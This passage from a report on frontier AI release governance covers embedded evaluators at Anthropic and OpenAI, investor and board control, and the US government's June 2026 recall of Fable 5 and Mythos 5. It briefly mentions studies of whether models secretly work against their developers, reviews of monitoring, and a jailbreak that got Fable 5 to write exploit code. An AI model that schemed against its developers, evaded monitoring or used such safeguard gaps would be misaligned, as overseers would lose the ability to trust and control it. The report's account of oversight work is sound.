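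These tests show what a finished or nearly finished model can do, but much less about how the company trained it, what went wrong along the way, or whether staff disagreed about the results. Embedded evaluators are supposed to investigate those questions.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that design details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share those details when the stakes justify it. Clubic's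 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six work apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* also describes a middle tier of evaluators, who will receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

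OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research, with a team of six for four months, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have provisionally agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring.
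- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors will see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training. This is considerably more than outside testers usually get, and it comes earlier, while the company can still change the model easily. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including an analysis of incidents inside the company, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower.

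| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff, with listed exceptions | Whatever the agreed task requires |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none; OpenAI gives Apollo and Transluce tools and computing power |
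| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Independent reports, though OpenAI can ask for a delay; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may dispute it publicly | Confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

OpenAI's right to ask for delays comes from its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The day before Anthropic published its own terms, METR asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

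Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the evaluator Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This rule helps protect secrets, but it also prevents those employees from raising concerns with Apollo in confidence, and the people with the most to report may be ones management did not think to approve. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

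A more basic gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That would bring an outsider closer to those decisions, but the study is about alignment tests, so it would not be an ethical review of how a product affects its users.

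### Who pays, and who chooses?

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an evaluator softens its findings to keep a client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

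The companies still choose their evaluators and can decline to invite one back. An organisation that exists to study frontier models has a lot to lose if it is denied access to them, even when no money is involved. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

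Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour whether or not the bank welcomes the examiner, while METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

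### When the evaluator disagrees

METR and Anthropic have already disagreed in public. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research so much that people would lose control of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. It also found that the public version of the report understated how much development was accelerating.

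Readers could not easily judge who was right, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR discloses this at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, say that the company had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

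Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster too, increasing the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but outsiders can't easily assess it because the company removed the evidence that would settle it. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its safety policy, which still left the company to judge whether it had crossed its own threshold.

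That assessment began before the embedded arrangement, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can redact only material in the agreed categories, so more of the evidence in a similar dispute should be public. How much more depends on those categories. Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a report on the pace of AI research can hardly avoid discussing either.

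If METR now objects to something at Anthropic and the company disagrees, METR can publish its objection and criticise any redactions, but Anthropic can still proceed. At OpenAI, what an assessor can publish depends on the assessor. Apollo can publish its conclusion and explain how redactions weakened the case for it. But if an engineer mentions in conversation that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo cannot report this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

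Transluce has the hardest position because it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. If it objected to an unreleased model, the objection would stay private during the weeks when publicity might affect the launch. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who can accept or reject its advice.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to the government that add checks inside and outside each company. Signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

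On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to catch mistakes and rule-breaking, are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the deadline for the standards they would check against.

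An audit of controls could fill part of the gap in OpenAI's current arrangements. An auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, whereas an evaluator like Apollo tests whether the model might deceive its developers. For GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, an auditor could check whether the researchers' concerns reached the person who made the decision, and how quickly.

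If an auditor finds that they did not and the company disputes this, the accord does not oblige the company to hold back the model. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. The finding can embarrass the company only if someone outside sees it, so auditors' right to publish is as important as their right to inspect.

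## What investors and commercial partners control

Investors determine whether a company can afford to train a model, and their terms affect how much it costs to delay the launch, though they don't take part in the launch decision itself. Commercial partners, which rent computers to the company or sell its models through their own cloud platforms, have similar influence, and several also own shares in it.

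| Source of influence | What the investor or partner can demand | Known effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Election of directors, who can replace the chief executive | No known case of an investor voting down a launch |
| Consent rights | A say before the company takes certain actions | A board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed GPT-4 |
| Funding conditions | Changes to the company before it gets the money | SoftBank pressed for OpenAI's restructuring, not for a launch |
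| Computing contracts | Payment for capacity, often whether or not the company uses it | A reason to launch, but no known order to do so |
| Revenue targets | The growth that the company has forecast | A reason to launch often |
| Cloud distribution | Terms and prominence on the partner's platform | Microsoft used GPT-4 in Bing before OpenAI released it |
| Share sales | A lower price, or no purchase at all | OpenAI cited growth after the launch of GPT-6 Astra to attract investors |

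### Microsoft's say over GPT-4

Microsoft once had a formal say over OpenAI's launches through a joint Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI (2023) wrote in a paper for the British government's AI safety summit that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". GPT-4 was the first model above that threshold. The board had no role in decisions about training.

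Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's approval at least once. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022, before the board had reviewed the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the test later. Keach Hagey describes another lapse in her book *The Optimist* (2025). Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one.

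The joint board could not physically prevent the test in India. OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, so Microsoft had a copy it could run by itself. The requirement that both companies agree could therefore work only if each waited for the other's approval.

OpenAI said in 2023 that the joint board's role might change. The approval procedure OpenAI published in 2025 has no step for Microsoft, and the joint board's current status is unclear.

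### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company, but it had no seat on the board.

On 17 November the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept his offer unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at an OpenAI valuation of about $86 billion, and the dispute put that sale in doubt.

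Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

The board's main means of stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted was its power to dismiss him, so the dispute matters here even though it wasn't about whether to release a particular model. Microsoft had no vote, but it helped to defeat that power because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs and computers to work on. Even before the dispute, the board had little involvement in release decisions. Toner later said that she and her fellow directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

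### OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. The total could fall to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year. SoftBank was using its money to change who controlled OpenAI, although the condition did not concern any one model.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing.

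The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the restructuring in court. They let it proceed after OpenAI made several commitments. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee, which stays with the foundation, can require more protections or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of the board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

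Management can amend the Preparedness Framework, but it cannot drop these commitments as easily, because OpenAI made them to state officials. OpenAI can still launch a model without the committee's consent.

The foundation can also appoint and remove all the company's directors. But at the time of the restructuring, the two boards had almost the same members, so a foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would mostly have been overruling fellow foundation directors. The commitments therefore required at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year.

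### Who appoints Anthropic's board?

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has divided control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders get one vote per share and cannot outvote the founders on these matters, even together.

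The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) counts four of the seven board seats as the trust's. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust fills only three by itself. For the seventh seat, which could break a tie, the trust nominates a director and the board's nominating committee has to consent. The founders will probably control that committee. One of them, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, will sit on it, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*

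The trust also lacked a working majority in the months before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and a seat that had been empty since a director resigned in May. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided the matter if the board had split evenly over a release in early October.

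NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a launch that management supported, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and those directors would then need enough votes to give management an order. Two of these directors, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they should at least hear about a serious problem. But a launch can go ahead in an afternoon, before the trustees and directors have had time to act.

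The trust may have more direct powers that outsiders can't see. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Verge he doubts that the trust will matter much, because it has no authority over day-to-day decisions (Tangermann, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, 2026).

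The founders and other shareholders can also dissolve the trust. According to NPR, this requires all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, imagines a fight over whether to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, in which the founders and employees could unite against the trustees and take away their control. Any one founder could prevent this by refusing, but if most founders wanted to launch and the trust did not, the threat alone might make the trustees cautious.

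### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the price it set for its listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). As shareholders they have very little say, because their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Amazon cannot use its shares to choose a director or demand an earlier launch, though they generally become ordinary voting shares if it sells them to an unrelated buyer.

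The two companies have more influence as suppliers and distributors. Both rent computers to Anthropic, offer its models to their own cloud customers, and build models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns investors that large cloud providers could favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A cloud provider could make a launch less successful even with no right to stop it. A partner can also report problems it finds in a model, as Amazon did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

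### Companies that founders control

At Google, Meta and xAI, outside shareholders have even less say. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that carry just over half the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, which ended the talks in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed on the stock market in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

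A founder with that much control can ignore investors whether they want a faster launch or a safer one. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted, and they did not have the votes to make it act. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, Reuters reports.

None of these three companies has a separate body like the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust that can choose a majority of its directors. Their boards can question a launch, but whoever controls the shares can replace the board.

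### The cost of waiting

A company that has promised to pay for computers needs revenue to pay for them. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that pace, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due.

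Many of these payments don't depend on how much computing Anthropic uses. thezvi quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that Anthropic must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), it also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, a competitor through xAI, for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. At that rate, if Anthropic held back a model for two months, it would still owe SpaceX about $6.2 billion.

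Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have already paid for equipment on the assumption of rapid progress, and so will not let the companies slow down. The size of the contracts supports this argument, but Anthropic can afford to hold back one model for a few months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing brought in more. Its older models would also keep earning money during a delay, and it could use the spare computers for testing. A long industry-wide slowdown would be much harder, because Anthropic signed these contracts expecting its revenue to keep growing fast.

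That growth depends on new models. In a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model that month, 10 days after Amodei had called for a slower pace.

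Customers can punish a company quickly when its models disappoint them. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. That would be extraordinary almost anywhere else, but thezvi considers it weak for Anthropic and attributes it partly to unpopular models and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra.

### What Anthropic tells investors about delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. NDTV Profit reports that the company had warned buyers that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this lowered the value of their shares in the near term. A shareholder who loses money because Anthropic delays a model will therefore find it hard to argue that the company hid the risk.

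Anthropic's other warnings concern what could happen if it does not wait long enough:

- It regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and it may fail to identify abilities that it should restrict.
- New models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.
- It may discover new abilities only after release, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", in words quoted by The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

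Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so listing one doesn't commit them to act on it. Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risk factors, against 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors can't tell from those pages how much revenue Anthropic would give up to make a model safer. Wang and Soni note that the draft did not disclose the company's spending on safety research, and that Anthropic called the returns on that spending unclear.

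The legal duty to balance profit with public benefit also leaves the company a lot of discretion. Experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say that Anthropic can largely decide for itself how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit is costly. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue a board that fails to balance these interests, but it gives no such right to people harmed by a model, so the parents of a lonely teenager, for example, would have to bring another kind of case.

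### Do investors reward speed or caution?

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, but it has given investors a similar message about new models. In October 2026 it was seeking commitments from them before Anthropic's listing. It told them that growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its executives know that another successful launch will help them raise more money.

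Yet OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only weeks earlier, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in the same year that it went public. Neither decision deterred investors. Buyers paid $83 for each Anthropic share, above the company's initial range of $70 to $78, and accepted a structure that gave them almost no control. We can't tell from the share price whether they admired Anthropic's caution or simply wanted part of a company whose revenue was growing by almost half in a quarter. But the sale does show that a company can reserve the right to delay a model and still raise a record amount of money.

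Liability and reputation give investors a selfish reason to want some caution. Meta's settlement shows how much liability can cost. Anthropic says it could face lawsuits over harm from its models, and that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public anger and new regulation for the whole industry. An investor who owned shares in every large AI company would have good reason to fear such an incident. But a company that launches too early keeps all the extra revenue, while its competitors share the damage to the industry's reputation.

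Large customers could push an AI company to delay a release or to speed it up. Two customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic. A customer that size could insist on more testing after a security failure, or move to a competitor whose newer model writes better code. In their accounts of the models they held back in 2026, the AI companies do not mention a customer or an investor asking for a delay.

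The timing encourages companies to release quickly, because revenue from a launch begins within days, while a lawsuit may take years and a settlement may come after the executives responsible have sold their shares. Some Anthropic employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. NPR puts the value of the employees' combined stake at about $232 billion. Many of the people who might object to a launch therefore also gain when the share price rises.

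Investors therefore have the most reason to want caution about failures that are sudden, public and easy to trace to one company, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computers. They have less reason to worry about harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic tells investors that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". It also describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. Studying those effects for a few months before a launch would delay revenue that investors can already forecast, and nobody has yet estimated the financial cost of the harm the delay would be meant to prevent.

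## How the US government came to review and recall models

Unlike an investor, a government can order a company to stop offering a model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 only to customers whose names the government had seen. The same administration had reduced oversight on its first day in office by rescinding a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

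### From voluntary tests to an executive order

CAISI's tests had been voluntary since OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in 2024. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that Trump's officials had both companies renegotiate those agreements to fit the president's AI Action Plan.

The day before Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements, news outlets reported that Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the White House to consider a compulsory review of new models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Officials argued for weeks over how strict the review should be and whether companies could refuse it.

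Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as director of CAISI after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures a model's ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks. If a model scores above a certain threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, can designate the model a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

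A company that takes part would go through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

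Under the order, the government's 30 days with a model come before its limited release, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a company limited the release to selected partners for a month, officials could have the model two months before the public did.

The order includes no step at which the government approves or rejects a model's release. The benchmark determines which models are powerful enough to be covered and does not assess whether they are safe to release. Officials can have a model for up to 30 days in advance, but they don't have to reach a verdict on it. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was useless to hackers would not be a covered frontier model, however much it harmed its users.

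Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That reassured companies that didn't want to have to get a permit for every new model. But the clause applies only to that part of the order, and a later section preserves any powers that departments hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

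The order also made CAISI less central to testing. The NSA director decides which models are covered, while the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is only consulted on the design of the process. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. It was unclear whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public.

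### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Fable 5 and Mythos shared the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept ordinary customers from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards.

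Researchers at Amazon then found a way round them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the problem to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official told Axios that the government then ran its own tests.

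On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned Dario Amodei on Trump's instructions. He said that Anthropic had to resolve the issue fast and that a letter was on its way. After it arrived at 5:21 pm, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, including foreign nationals on its own staff in the United States.

The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising what the letter meant. Lutnick replied that the goal was to take the models offline, according to the same official. The export restriction had in effect recalled the models worldwide, three days after their launch.

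Anthropic complied but said the government had made a mistake. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of the problem, with no written details. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which programmers ask AI models to do every day. The company objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every model on the market has flaws of this kind, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

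### How serious was the flaw?

The government feared that this jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, would give anyone the full cyber abilities of Mythos, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attacks. In response, Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter to the administration that other leading models had the issue Amazon had found.

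This is good evidence that Amazon's examples did not give attackers new abilities. It doesn't rule out that the same trick, with more effort, could have produced something worse. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the result. But the government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders could examine only Anthropic's case. Soon after the shutdown, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that officials had released neither the order nor their reasons for it.

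Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and argued that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate and asked for more, according to the official who spoke to Axios. But Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but they give very different impressions of how badly Fable 5 needed fixing.

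The main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the older Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests instead. Classifiers can't perfectly identify a user's intent, so Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety. Fable 5 had already launched with a wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and customers had complained about it.

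Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging. A programmer trying to find out why a payment page crashes may ask the model to look for weaknesses in the code, and an attacker would ask for much the same thing. Anthropic did not publish a figure for these false flags to compare with the 99%, so outsiders cannot tell how much ordinary use the company gave up to block a technique that, by its own account, posed little danger.

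The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models, and it was available again to customers worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*.

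Anthropic also promised the government more than it had before. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign staff to work with government testers, supply computing power for their research, and report serious jailbreaks quickly.

It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how bad a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on ease of use, because the user had to do little more than ask. An agreed scale would have shown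 the two sides in the June dispute which criteria they disagreed about, though it would not have settled the dispute.

### Can export law reach a chatbot?

Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has regularly used such letters to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. They take effect without a public rule or a hearing.

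Using one on an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the department relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of its own export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

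The law firm's first doubt concerns remote access. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model's weights stay on the provider's servers and the customer receives only an answer. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Businesses had relied on that advice for years, and it was still on the department's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, because Congress sometimes writes into law a power that an agency already claims.

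It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under the act, which defines the word as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter named no such item. A Biden-era rule had covered model weights, but not models themselves, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

The order's scope was another problem. The rules on military intelligence concern particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, so Canadians fell under the same ban as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but objects that a worry about a few countries doesn't obviously justify a rule for all of them.

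Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. So the judge never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

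### GPT-5.6 and the request to wait

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable recall. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman that week, wanting to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

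The limited release began on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI sent the government customers' names and received feedback on them. The company said it had agreed to this because it thought it was the quickest way to a wider release, but that it did not want it to become the "long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites reporting that the White House then cleared the model. General release followed on 9 July.

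| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
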